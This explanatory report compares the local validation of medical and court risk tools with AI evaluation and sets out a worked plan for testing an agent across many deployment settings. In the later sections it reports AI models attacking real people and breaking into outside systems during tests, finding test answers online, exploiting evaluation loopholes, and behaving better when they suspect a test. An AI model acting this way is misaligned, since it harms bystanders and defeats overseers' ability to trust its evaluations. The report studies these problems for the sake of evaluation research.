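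The benefit of correcting the slope after shifting the intercept varied by disease. In acute heart failure, the intercept shift removed 81% of the typical calibration error. In chronic heart failure, where the median slope was 0.46, it removed only 23%, and correcting the slope then removed 94% of what was left.

A third of the validations still showed harm after both corrections. Weak ranking is a likely reason, since recalibration can't improve it. Before any updating, half of the validations with an AUC of at least 0.7 were free of harm at all three thresholds, compared with 9% of those below 0.7. For first cardiovascular events, more than a fifth of models were still harmful at the extreme thresholds after the researchers re-estimated every weight. However, the researchers counted any loss as harm, no matter how small, so some of these losses may be trivial.

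The researchers appear to have fitted and tested each update on the same trial, which makes the updated models look better than they would on new patients. This favours re-estimation most, because it fits the most parameters, yet re-estimation prevented no more harm overall than correcting the intercept and slope. An adopter whose tool already ranks patients usefully should therefore try those two corrections before re-estimating the weights.

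### Re-estimating the weights or starting again

New weights are worth considering when the AUC is well below the model-based C statistic, which suggests that the predictors work differently in the new setting. But new weights are hard to estimate precisely. Suppose a county releases 300 people, 60 of whom have missed a court date before. Ten of those 60 miss court after release, compared with 20 of the other 240. An earlier missed date therefore multiplies the estimated odds of missing court by 2.2, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 5, so the county can't tell whether the factor is useless or very important. A full model would need several such weights.

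A local model can also use predictors that the borrowed tool lacks. In Washington State, for example, a 1999 law required the prisons department to use a risk assessment. The department adopted the LSI-R, found that it performed poorly in a local validation, and built its own tool. The most detailed case for local development concerns a later version of that tool, the STRONG-R.

### The case for local tools

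In 2016, Tennessee gave its Department of Correction six months to adopt a validated assessment. That was too little time to build one, so the department worked in stages with the STRONG-R's developers.

The developers selected 26,364 cases from people already assessed in Washington, using 16 facts that both states recorded to match them closely to people supervised in Tennessee. Before matching, those facts predicted which state a person came from with an AUC of 0.71. Afterwards the AUC was 0.52, little better than guessing. The developers fitted Version 1.0 to this "proxy" sample, and Tennessee began using it in 2017. Once they had two years of outcomes for 17,689 people in Tennessee, the developers re-estimated the weights to make Version 2.0.

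The table gives the average AUC for four outcomes: any new felony conviction, and convictions for violent, property and drug felonies.

| Version and place of test | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Washington weights, tested in Washington | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Washington weights, tested in Tennessee | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Version 1.0 (proxy sample), tested in Tennessee | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Version 2.0 (local weights), tested in Tennessee | 0.75 | 0.74 |

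The unadjusted tool lost 27% of its advantage over guessing for men and 39% for women, more than the 17% median for cardiovascular models tested on distantly related patients. Version 2.0 recovered almost all of the lost advantage. Using the proxy sample produced part of this gain before anyone had local outcomes, but most of it came from the Tennessee data.

Hamilton and colleagues describe such gains in "effect sizes", counting a change of 0.06 in the AUC as one full effect size. That is roughly the average width of the bands on a common scale that rates an AUC as weak from 0.56, moderate from 0.64 and strong from 0.71. It is much smaller than one standard deviation, which is what readers who know the term from psychology may take it to mean. If scores follow bell curves of equal width among people who reoffend and people who don't, raising the AUC from 0.64 to 0.70 moves the two averages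 further apart by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gain is still worth having, since it is about as large as the typical variation in a cardiovascular model's AUC between settings.

The same team found gains of this size across ten states. *Prediction is Local* (Hamilton, Kigerl and Kowalski, 2021) used assessments of 494,050 young people to compare ways of choosing items, weighting answers, defining reoffending and fitting models to a jurisdiction. Models that combined the best choices improved by one full effect size. The team's earlier report, *Optimizing Juvenile Assessment Performance* (Hamilton, Kigerl and Kowalski, 2020), puts the gain from models specific to an outcome and a jurisdiction at just over one effect size. Some of that gain comes from predicting different offences separately, such as violence and drug offences, which a general tool could also do.

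Results elsewhere would probably be weaker. The Tennessee researchers repeatedly fitted Version 2.0 to nine-tenths of the local data and tested it on the remaining tenth. This guards against overfitting but is still internal validation, whereas the Washington weights were tested in a new setting. Nobody had yet tested Version 2.0 on people assessed in later years. The researchers had also helped to create the tool, and studies by developers tend to report higher AUCs.

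The study didn't measure calibration either. In the proxy sample, 22% of people had a new felony conviction, compared with 16% in Tennessee. Anyone who turned Version 1.0's scores into probabilities would probably have overestimated the risk in Tennessee by more than a third, even though matching had made the two groups look alike. Choosing Washington cases that resemble Tennessee's can correct for differences in recorded characteristics, but it can't show how often such people reoffend in Tennessee.

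### The case for general tools

The PSA's developers took the opposite approach and pooled about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which supports courts using the tool. That averages 2,500 cases per jurisdiction. If 6% of people were arrested for new violence, an average-sized jurisdiction would have about 150 such arrests, too few to estimate nine weights precisely. Pooling provides far more data for estimating each weight, and a pattern that holds across hundreds of courts is less likely to be peculiar to one of them.

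Local development is also expensive. Tennessee convened a group of 35 staff and experts, bought new software, trained its assessors and set up a team to check their work. Its assessment has 96 items and takes about 45 minutes, whereas the PSA has nine factors and needs no interview.

A shared tool lets a state compare its courts and train staff once. The PSA was in use in 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts by December 2025, and *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* gives consistency between jurisdictions as one of its purposes, while calling local validation essential. The consistency is limited because people with the same score miss court at quite different rates in different districts. But each district can keep the common points and publish its own failure rates, which corrects both the average and the spread without new weights.

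RTI International, the research institute that has tested the PSA in several counties, planned to adapt it to one jurisdiction using local data, compare the result with the original, and publish new scoring instructions if the local version did better. The published summaries for Fulton, Pierce and Thurston counties cover the original PSA and don't report whether a localized version would predict outcomes more accurately. In Thurston, the original's AUCs were 0.67 for missed court appearances, 0.68 for new arrests and 0.64 for new violence.

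DeMichele et al. (2020), in *Public safety assessment*, tested the PSA on 164,597 cases in Kentucky and called for localized studies and ongoing refinement. Hamilton and Ursino, in *Advancing pretrial assessments*, report that a pretrial tool built with local data was more accurate than the PSA and two other general tools. A new tool has an advantage when its developers compare it with older ones in the place they designed it for, so other researchers need to test this result on later cases.

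The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because their evidence comes from places of different sizes. The ten-state study had an average of about 49,000 young people per state, which is probably enough data for a state to improve on borrowed weights. A county with 300 releases a year has too little data to do that, and should use a general tool with local failure rates, pooled with those of similar neighbours if necessary. For places between these sizes, an analyst can pull the local weights towards the general ones, letting them differ only as far as the data justify.

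### When to reject a tool

An adopter should reject a tool if, after recalibration, it has a lower net benefit than a simple policy such as treating everybody. A calibration slope near zero is another reason to reject it, because the scores then carry almost no local information. A third reason is that the tool predicts an outcome that doesn't fit the decision, as when a sepsis alert meant to give early warning predicts billing codes. The adopter can also reject part of a tool, as Multnomah County did when it hid the PSA's violence flag from judges.

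A tool can fail even when the information behind it is useful. *Comparing conventional and machine learning approaches to risk assessment* examines a questionnaire used in domestic-abuse cases. The conventional predictions were less accurate than a rule that used only the base rate. This comparison is harsh if the rule gets its accuracy by labelling everyone low-risk, but the conventional predictions missed dangerous cases about as often as the rule did. Models based on the same answers did better when the researchers treated a missed case as worse than a false alarm. Models based on two years of criminal history did better still, and adding the questionnaire to them helped little. In a case like this, recalibrating the old scores would be a poor use of money.

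If an adopter rejects a tool, staff still have to make the decisions it would have informed, so the adopter should compare the tool with what staff would do without it, not with perfect prediction.

### Monitoring after adoption

An updated tool is fitted to past data, so it can go out of date just as the original can. Minnesota's prisons department had a tool built on its own population and still had to adjust the weights to keep it accurate. Hamilton and colleagues advise checking every two to three years whether a tool needs refinement, and cite national guidelines that recommend revalidation every five years.

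The adopter can run some checks much more often, such as counting each month how many people receive each score and how many records lack a predictor. A sudden change often means that a form, database or intake policy has changed. These checks matter most when outcomes take a long time to observe. Tennessee's analysts had to wait 30 months for each person, because they allowed two years for new offences and another six months for the courts to convict.

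As outcomes arrive, the adopter can compare them with the predictions. A hospital that scores 2,000 patients a quarter and expects 200 events should see about 174 to 226 in most quarters if the model is right. A count of 240 would justify an investigation. A county that expects 30 events a year could see anything from 20 to 40 by chance, so it would need several years to detect moderate drift.

Correcting a model automatically after every deviation would be dangerous. Successful treatment also lowers the number of events, so a program that keeps lowering the intercept could eventually classify the treated patients as too low-risk to treat. The adopter should first find the cause of the deviation, then test the proposed update on recent cases not used to fit it. The adopter should also record which version produced each score so that later analysts know which model they are testing.

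### The FDA's rules for planned changes

Updating is harder when the model is a medical device, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a particular version before it goes on sale. Makers of AI devices have usually kept them "locked", meaning the algorithm doesn't change after review. Under the FDA's proposed solution, which Healthcare Dive traces to a 2019 discussion paper, a manufacturer can ask the agency to approve a plan for future changes along with the device.

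The current version of this policy is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance from August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the intended modifications;
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new marketing submission for each. The policy applies to all three main routes to market, including those for devices similar to an existing product and for high-risk devices that need full approval. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new submission, and that the guidance covers labelling and quality systems.

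A manufacturer might propose a plan to recalibrate a risk model's intercept and slope with recent data. It would state in advance how many events it needs, which later patients it will use for testing, and what result would stop the release. Adding a new predictor or patient group would be harder to justify under the same plan.

These are recommendations, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities. The recommendations are written for manufacturers and don't cover court tools. People disagree about how to regulate models that hospitals build themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, instead of treating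 them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated.

Other parts of the policy are unfinished. FDA's parallel guidance for all medical devices, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), was still a draft in May 2026. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency hoped to draft guidance on generative AI within twelve months and planned to finalize its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their working lives.

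## How far the comparison with AI evaluation holds

The record of risk models can guide AI evaluation only if it is clear whether the risk tool is being compared to the AI system or to the evaluation itself. Both comparisons are useful, but they call for different studies, and terms such as "base rate" and "calibration" mean different things in each.

### Two comparisons

In the first comparison, the AI system is the tool, and each request a chatbot answers is like a defendant the PSA scores. An evaluation is then like a validation study in one setting, with its own mix of requests, surrounding software and scoring rules. When a company offers the system to new users or connects it to new software, that is like moving the tool to a new jurisdiction.

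In the second comparison, the evaluation corresponds to the risk tool and each model to a defendant. The evaluation turns a model's answers to test questions into a score, which people use to predict how the model will behave. The predicted event might be that the model fails at more than a stated share of its tasks in its first year of use. A new kind of model, such as one that works for days without supervision, corresponds to a new population, and a given score may not mean the same thing for it as for earlier chatbots.

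| Term | The AI system as the tool | The evaluation as the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Person scored | A request or task | An AI model |
| Base rate | Share of requests that are dangerous | Share of models that have the stated failure in use |
| Case mix | Spread of requests by topic, language and difficulty | Spread of models by ability, developer and training |
| Discrimination | How well the system separates requests it should treat differently | How well scores rank models by how often they fail in use |
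| Calibration | Agreement between the failure rate in the test and in use | Agreement between the failure rate a score predicts and the rate in use |

The base rate matters in the first comparison for the same reason as in Town A and Town B. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of dangerous requests and 2% of harmless ones. In a test where half the requests are dangerous, 98% of its refusals are correct. Now suppose that in use it separates the two kinds of request just as well, but only one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of a million requests, it refuses 950 dangerous ones and 19,980 harmless ones, so fewer than 5% of its refusals are correct.

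The choice of comparison also determines how many cases a study has. An evaluation that puts 10,000 questions to six models has 10,000 cases per model if it compares questions, but only six cases if it compares models. Six models make 15 pairs, so ranking one more pair correctly would raise the share of correctly ranked pairs by almost seven percentage points.

To check an evaluation in the second sense, researchers would have to take models already in use and see whether those with worse scores failed more often. Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from comparing one test with another, which is easier. These comparisons can show that a result depends on the setup or the task, but not which result is closest to ordinary use.

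### Changing the software around a model

A scaffold is the software around a model that supplies its prompts and tools and can split its work into steps. Most safety benchmarks test models without one, although many companies deploy models inside scaffolds. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much scaffolds affect safety benchmark results for six leading models, as available in February 2026.

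The study used four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct has a model write out its reasoning between steps, and a multi-agent scaffold passes the work between several calls to the model. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each to a separate call and combines the answers. Gringras registered the plan in advance and collected 60,112 scored evaluations. A separate experiment with five models compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of them.

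| Change in the test | Change in measured safety (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| ReAct instead of direct answers, all models | −0.8 |
| Multi-agent instead of direct answers, all models | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce instead of direct answers, all models | −7.3 |
| Open-ended instead of multiple-choice, bias | +4.8 |
| Open-ended instead of multiple-choice, sycophancy | +19.6 |
| Map-reduce, sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 | −16.8 |
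| Map-reduce, sycophancy, Llama 4 | +18.8 |

The first two scaffolds made little difference on average. Map-reduce produced about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions (95% confidence interval, 6.4 to 8.1 more per 100). Much of its effect may come from a change in the question. When this scaffold split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the separate calls received something closer to an open-ended question. In the second experiment, Gringras used a scaffold that gave the whole question to three calls and combined their answers. In the multiple-choice format, models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without this scaffold. In the open-ended format, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it.

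The format effects are partly effects of scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open-ended ones. If Gringras had identified refusals by searching for keywords instead of using a model as judge, four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or overstated. Scoring also affected the sepsis studies, where the AUC changed when researchers changed the definition of sepsis without changing the alert.

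The averages also hide changes in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Opus 4.6 look much worse and Llama 4 much better. A company that relied on the average drop of 7.3 points would have expected the wrong result for both models.

Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration they deploy, and the Opus and Llama results support this. But the study has one author, who built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. The map-reduce result held up when Gringras left Opus out, and Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the work with software built another way.

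### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal, so players have to explore to find out what to do. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026).

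The gap was even larger for the previous version, which scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. EconoTimes (2026) notes that the standard run used the maximum reasoning effort, so a low effort setting can't explain the lower score.

Memory probably explains much of it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it selects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes testing two settings on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One retained the model's earlier reasoning, and the other condensed a long history so that the model could keep working from it. With both on, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had passed the first.

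Both scores depend on the setup in which the model was tested. The 100% is more relevant to a company that uses GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's memory settings, and the 70.3% is more relevant to a company whose own software discards the model's earlier reasoning. A standard setup makes models easier to compare because it treats them all alike, but it may test some of them in a form that few customers use. Developers also choose which figure to publicise. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlighted the 99.9%.

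The setup can even change which model appears to be ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard setup but lower than the 100% Astra scored on an adapted one. Comparing Fable's score with Astra's 100% would be unfair unless someone also tested Fable on a setup adapted to it.

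### Benchmark scores and real work

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also gives models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results against the standard it expects of its staff. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the index in November. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models compared met the staff standard on any task.

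Models with similar index scores do not always show such a gap. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had found the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 65%, with index scores of 164 and 166. Someone who knew only the index scores therefore could not have predicted whether two models with similar scores would do equally well at Epoch's work.

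GPT-6.2 Astra might do better on another organisation's work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked it first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design, although it was weak at software engineering. The two attempts to test realistic work disagree about which model is better, so a company with different work would need its own test.

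Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores diverge from performance in real work: benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI models could do, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Bengio and colleagues call the leading systems "jagged" because they may excel at difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones, such as counting objects in an image or recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. An average score conceals this unevenness, and it also conceals the exploitation of loopholes in evaluations, which Bengio and colleagues report is becoming more common.

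*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates three steps between a score and a decision to deploy. The score has to reflect the model's ability, that ability has to carry over to real use, and the model has to act safely when it is used. Each step can fail. Some models found the answers to cybersecurity tests in online blogs, which raised their scores. In another test, a scoring bug understated a model's performance by 16%. Software maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a test of fixing faults in real programs. If that share applied to a model with an 80% pass rate, maintainers would accept its work on about 40% of the tasks.

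### Ranking and failure rates

Several court tools kept much of their ability to rank people in new places, but the rates attached to their scores became wrong. Static-99R, whose ranking held up in many countries, is the clearest case. AI results on ability roughly follow this pattern. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, the top two models on Epoch's index at the time, also led on its work tasks, but their absolute scores did not carry over. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The same model scored 65% on Epoch's work tasks.

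The ranking is less dependable among models of similar ability, such as the best two or three that a buyer is choosing between. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering. Risk models have the same weakness when the case mix is narrow, as when a doctor tries to rank patients who are all about equally ill.

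For safety, there is little evidence that even the ranking of models holds in a new setting. When the six models in Gringras's study answered the sycophancy questions directly, the best and worst scores were 38 percentage points apart. Switching to map-reduce shifted Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 by 35.6 points relative to each other, nearly as much as that range. Gringras also estimated how reliably an average over the four benchmarks would distinguish the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.251, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.879. Six models and four benchmarks are too few to show whether such an average is useless or very good.

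Safety rankings may be less stable because a new setup can change the question a model receives, whereas a defendant's age and earlier convictions are the same in every court. Gringras cites research in which safety scores were strongly correlated with general ability, so even an evaluation that ranks models consistently in many settings could be measuring mostly how capable they are.

These limits matter more to a regulator than to a buyer. A buyer can choose between two models using a reliable ranking, but a regulator needs a failure rate to decide whether a model fails rarely enough to release. None of these studies measured failure rates in ordinary use, so they can't show that any evaluation is calibrated.

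### Open-ended inputs and disputed outcomes

The methods for carrying performance estimates from one population to another depend on every kind of case in the new population having also occurred in the original one. A court can check this for the PSA by listing the combinations of its nine factors that occur locally and looking for them in the developers' data. An AI system accepts almost any text, and often images, files and the output of other programs. An evaluator can sort requests by topic or language, but can't establish that every kind of request in the new setting also occurred in the test.

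Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, examine evaluations that describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. An evaluator who infers behaviour in use from the answers has to assume that the answers predict what the model does inside a scaffold, and that its behaviour carries over from one real situation to another. The authors doubt the first assumption because agents differ from question-answering models in the inputs they receive, the actions they can take, how they interact with their surroundings and how they process information.

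Their example is a model that learns it will be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model reads a short text saying that its replacement arrives tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. A working agent would instead see lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a folder of deployment files and a cheerful email that mentions an update to a new version. It would have to work out that the email was about its own replacement, and nobody would offer it the option of copying itself.

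Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. Gringras's study counts somewhat against their argument because it found that ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds had small average effects, but the models in it were still only answering questions and could not do damage.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise and deliberately left the internet connection on. The model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then ran the model in simulated copies of the exercise (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so an evaluator who had only asked the question would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

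AI evaluation also lacks an agreed outcome to measure. Courts can count arrests. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* points out that arrests depend on policing as well as offending, but each arrest has a date and a case number, so two researchers with the same records should reach similar counts. Nobody keeps a comparable register of harmful chatbot answers. The same instructions may help one user repair a lock and another break into a house, and the company that runs the chatbot rarely learns which happened.

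### Changing systems and changing users

A court can use the same nine factors for years, but AI developers replace their models much faster. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests models before release, published assessments of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The November assessment reports observations from 23 September on an early snapshot of the model. A local study that took six months would describe a version that many users had already stopped using.

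Evidence from the old version still has some value, as evidence from a similar hospital does, but it becomes evidence about a population rather than about the tool in use. Rapid progress can also make a test too easy. When models solve nearly every task, their scores no longer distinguish between them. METR gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5 but could not set an upper limit on what the model could do.

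Users change as well. They learn which wording works, and people with bad intentions look for wording that gets past a refusal. Users also choose tasks to suit the model, and advice on how to choose changes each model's case mix. Mowshowitz, for example, recommends Fable 5.2 for long and difficult work and considers the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 about as good for most everyday purposes.

Suppose an old model fails on 5% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and a new model fails on 2% and 20%. If 10% of the old model's tasks are hard, it fails 8.5% of the time. If users trust the new model with harder work, so that 70% of its tasks are hard, it fails 14.6% of the time. The new model is better at both kinds of task but fails more often in use, so an evaluator who ranked the two by reported failures would wrongly rank the old model higher.

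A single AI system also serves many settings at once. A faulty update to a popular chatbot can reach all its users on the same day, whereas a poor risk tool in one county affects only that county. At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. In some countries over half the population used AI, but the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A test built from current users' requests would therefore include few from the places where use has the most room to grow. The average score across all users could also be high even if the system failed badly in one language or profession.

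### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a risk tool, an AI model may behave differently when it takes the situation for a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.)

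Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal signals to try to measure whether the model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than only considering it. According to the summary in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the signals connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

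*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task that gives a model an easy opportunity to cheat. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice chose the change of wording most likely to show an effect, so the drop may differ in size on other tasks.

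Even a moderate effect could ruin calibration. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases where it suspects a test and in 10% of the others. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation cases, the measured misbehaviour rate is about 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of cases in ordinary use, it misbehaves in about 9.6% of them, seven times the measured rate.

Suspicion can also make behaviour worse, so an evaluator can't multiply every result by seven. In the AISI exercise, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it attacked were part of a simulation, and gave invalid justifications for believing so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real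 internet. A model may behave better under test because it expects a grade, or worse because it believes nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Repeated tests of the same system

Some differences favour AI evaluation. Evaluators can repeat a test on the same model, but a court can't release the same defendant repeatedly to see how often that person misses a hearing. AISI ran Mythos 5 through its exercise 43 times, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of those runs. That is a rate of 21% (95% confidence interval roughly 11% to 35%), so a single run would probably have shown no such actions.

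Evaluators can also change one thing at a time. When OxRec moved from Sweden to England, the people, the records and the definition of reoffending all changed together, and researchers had to argue afterwards about which change mattered. Gringras could keep the model and the questions and change only the scaffold. peralice could estimate the effect of announcing a test by adding one sentence. After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues could put the same model back into a copy of the situation, whereas a hospital can't rerun a missed sepsis case with a different alert.

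An evaluator can run a model on the same request with and without a safeguard and observe both results. This removes one form of the selective labels problem, at least within the test. Courts face that problem because they never learn whether a detained defendant would have come to a hearing.

AI evaluation also has better records. Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading the logs of what an AI agent did at each step, because a pass or fail mark can hide a shortcut, a faulty question or a dangerous action. In tests of airline customer service agents, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the tests to seriously underestimate how consistently the agents could succeed. In New Mexico, by contrast, many of the jail release logs were missing.

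Large archives still need careful searching. Anthropic first looked for unauthorised access in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. A fourth turned up among tests with internet access that the scan had missed. Anthropic then ran a first pass over 481 million transcripts from many kinds of test and training, used Claude to review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no further cases as serious.

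Repeating a test mainly makes its estimate more precise for the conditions tested. With another thousand runs of AISI's exercise, testers would narrow the interval around 21% but learn little about how often Mythos 5 oversteps its instructions while editing a company's accounts. Repeated validations of cardiovascular models elsewhere had the same limit. AI testers, however, can create many of the missing conditions themselves, without waiting for another hospital or court to adopt the tool.

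## Planning an AI evaluation for many deployment settings

A company that sells one AI agent to hospitals, banks and law firms will probably deploy it in new settings after the evaluation ends. In cardiology, even after a hundred earlier validations, a model's AUC in the next hospital could still fall within a wide range. An AI evaluation with thousands of test items from one setting also leaves performance in other settings uncertain. Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by sampling settings as well as items before release.

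### Stating the claim and choosing the settings

The plan should begin with a claim specific enough for the test to prove wrong. For a hypothetical accounting agent, the claim could be that "when version 3 is connected to email and the accounts database, staff at each organisation on the attached list have to reverse a payment or entry it made on fewer than 3% of invoices." *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends stating the population, task, organisational context and AI implementation that a finding covers, and what further evidence would justify extending it. It also recommends keeping the same model version throughout a study, since an update partway through would mix results from two systems.

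Suppose the attached list of intended settings names 60 organisations that have ordered the agent. They differ in language, software, staff experience and the kind of invoices they receive, and any of these could change the failure rate. The evaluators draw 12 of the 60 at random, because the developer might pick those that suit the agent. Developers' own studies of court tools tended to report higher AUCs than other studies did.

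The developer may use four of the 12 to adjust the agent's prompts and safeguards. An independent tester keeps the other eight for the final test. Without this separation, the test would be only an internal validation.

For each of the eight organisations, the tester runs the agent on a random sample of past invoices in a copy of the organisation's own software. The tester must use the same grading rule everywhere, because differences in grading would otherwise look like differences between settings, as differences in the definition of sepsis did for hospital alerts.

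### Eight organisations and a ninth

The table gives invented results for 5,000 invoices in each organisation.

| Organisation | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 15 | 0.30% |
| Online shop | 24 | 0.48% |
| University | 33 | 0.66% |
| Hospital | 44 | 0.88% |
| Bank | 57 | 1.14% |
| City council | 75 | 1.50% |
| Law firm | 103 | 2.06% |
| Shipping company | 167 | 3.34% |
| All | 518 | 1.30% |

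Pooling all 40,000 invoices gives a failure rate of 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2% to 1.4%, but none of the eight organisations has a rate inside that interval. The interval applies only to this mix of invoices, so it can't be used to predict the failure rate at a ninth organisation.

To estimate the range for a ninth, the analyst converts each rate to log-odds, which keeps the range from going below zero. The eight values have an average of −4.6, equivalent to a rate of 1.0%, and a standard deviation of 0.8. (A little of that spread is chance, which the calculation ignores.) If both figures were known exactly, the 95% prediction interval would be

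−4.6 ± 1.96 × 0.8, or −6.16 to −3.03

Converted back to rates, that is 0.2% to 4.6%. But the analyst has estimated both figures from only eight organisations, so the interval has to be wider:

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here k is the number of settings, s is the standard deviation between them, and t is the multiplier from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.36 for eight settings. The range becomes 0.14% to 7.0%. The next table shows how the range would change with the number of organisations if the average and standard deviation stayed the same.

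| Organisations tested | 95% range for the failure rate in a new one |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06% to 15% |
| 8 | 0.14% to 7.0% |
| 20 | 0.18% to 5.3% |
| Enough to know both figures exactly | 0.21% to 4.6% |

Testing four times as many invoices in the same eight organisations would halve the width of the pooled interval but leave the range for a new organisation almost unchanged. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to test fewer invoices in more organisations.

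The range depends on the assumptions that the log-odds follow a bell curve across organisations and that the new organisation resembles a random draw from the list. Eight values are too few to check the first assumption, so the ends of the range are rough. The range does not apply to a kind of customer missing from the list, such as a court that wants the agent to handle fines.

### Deciding in advance what blocks release

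The evaluators should write down what each result will lead to before they see any results. For the accounting agent, the rule might have three parts:

- If the top of the range for a new organisation is below 3%, the agent can go to all 60.
- If it is not, the agent can go only to tested organisations whose own 95% interval lies below 3%.
- If the agent ever pays money to an account that appears on no invoice, release stops until the developer finds the cause.

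The top of the range is 7.0%, so the agent fails the first test. Seven of the eight organisations pass the second test, but the shipping company does not, because its interval runs from 2.8% to 3.8%. If the estimates are right, about one new organisation in nine would have a failure rate above 3%.

A developer who saw the results first could have argued that the pooled rate of 1.3% was well below the limit, or that the shipping company was unusual and should be left out.

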